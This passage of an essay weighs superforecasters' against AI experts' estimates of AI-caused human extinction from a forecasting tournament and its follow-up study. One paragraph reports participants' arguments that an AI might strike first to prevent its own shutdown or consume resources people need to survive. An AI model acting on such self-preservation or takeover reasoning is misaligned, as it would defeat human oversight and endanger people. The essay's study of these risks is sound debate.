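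The institute's AI and climate experts were different people, which weakens this objection. The climate experts' errors don't show that the AI experts tend to exaggerate change, but they may reflect a tendency among experts in general, who perhaps hear more about promising developments in their own field than about the obstacles. Experts in the tournament also tended to see more danger in their own subject than superforecasters did. So some of the AI experts' lead could come from a general habit of expecting change, which is another reason to use a ratio closer to 3 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

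### Extinction depends on more than the speed of AI

AI could cause human extinction only if somebody built a sufficiently powerful AI, the AI acted against human interests, and it succeeded in killing nearly everyone. The resolved questions provide evidence mainly about the first of these conditions.

The two groups mostly agreed that AGI would probably exist by 2100. The superforecasters gave a 74.8% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that it exists, and the AI experts gave 87%. If AI can cause extinction only after that point, the superforecasters' 0.38% extinction estimate implies a risk of about 0.5% once AGI exists, and the experts' 3% implies about 3.4%. The ratio between the groups falls only from 7.9 to 6.8. On this calculation, nearly all of the gap comes from what the groups expected to happen after AGI arrives, which is why Alexander expects news of faster progress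 to change the superforecasters' estimate only a little.

Hadshar summarises the disagreements in the teams' written arguments. Participants who saw little danger pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that killing them would take an AI great effort for little gain. They also expected people to defend themselves, governments to regulate AI, and organisations to keep it away from critical systems. Participants who saw more danger answered that an AI might strike first to prevent its own shutdown, or use up resources that people need to survive. They also thought organisations would hand over control because AI would be much more efficient.

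Some of these questions are about politics, war and institutions, the subjects on which superforecasters earned their reputation. The AI experts have no such record. A reasonable approach might therefore give the experts more weight on how fast AI will improve and how hard it is to control, and the superforecasters more weight on how governments and societies will respond. The tournament didn't collect separate estimates for each step, so nobody can calculate the combined estimate from its data.

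The record is still relevant to the later steps, though, because how easily people could defend themselves depends on how capable the AI is, and the superforecasters underestimated AI's abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute found in a follow-up study that the sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption leads to low forecasts of test scores and low estimates of extinction risk. If it failed for the test scores, we should trust it less for extinction as well. But it was useful on climate technology and on the many questions where little changed, so the AI results are a reason to doubt it only for AI.

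The participants in the follow-up study didn't expect short-run results to settle much. The answer to one of the best questions they found that would resolve by 2030 would, on average, close the gap between the sceptics and the worried group by about 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Over the next thousand years, though, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm, such as a major fall in population or well-being, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about when the harm would come, so the speed correction matters more than Alexander allows. If sceptics expect serious trouble centuries from now because they think AI will take that long to become dominant, evidence that AI is moving faster than they thought should shift some of that risk into this century. But these harms were much broader than extinction, so we can't tell how much of the 30%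 this argument applies to.

### How much the participants knew about AI

Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, noticed no participants with substantial expertise in machine learning, which is a reason to doubt both groups. Alexander adds that many participants had probably never met the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that a few months of discussion, alongside many other questions, may not be enough to understand them. If he is right, the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate is partly a first reaction to an unfamiliar subject, and the wrong forecasts of test scores came from the same ignorance.

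The follow-up study is evidence against this explanation. Its sceptics spent weeks on AI risk alone, and both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, yet the sceptics' median hardly moved. Some of them may still have misunderstood AI, but lack of time and attention can't explain most of the gap.

A shortage of knowledge would also weaken the experts' 3% estimate. Commenters in *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* suggest several reasons that number may be too high. Many of the experts had been to effective altruism meetups, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to volunteer for a tournament about extinction. Participants also saw a list of earlier estimates of the risk from AI, most around 5%, and the experts may have stayed closer to that number than the superforecasters did. One commenter replied that selection can work the other way, because a skilled forecaster who becomes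 worried about AI may take a job in AI safety and stop being a generalist.

Estimates of small probabilities are also very sensitive to how the question is asked. The same discussion cites a finding from the tournament's report that members of the public put the risk of extinction at 5% with one form of the question and at about 1 in 15 million with another. Experts and superforecasters are presumably less easily swayed, but the eightfold gap between their estimates is small compared with the change in the public's answers.

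Karger warns that people tend to assume the truth lies between the forecasts they collect. Every weighted average of the two medians depends on that assumption. Since both groups underestimated all four AI results, the true risk could be higher than 3%. It could also be lower than 0.38%, if killing everyone is as difficult as the superforecasters think and the experts' interest in the subject has inflated their estimate. Giving the experts more weight because they forecast test scores better moves the average toward 3%, but it provides no evidence that the true risk lies between the two medians.
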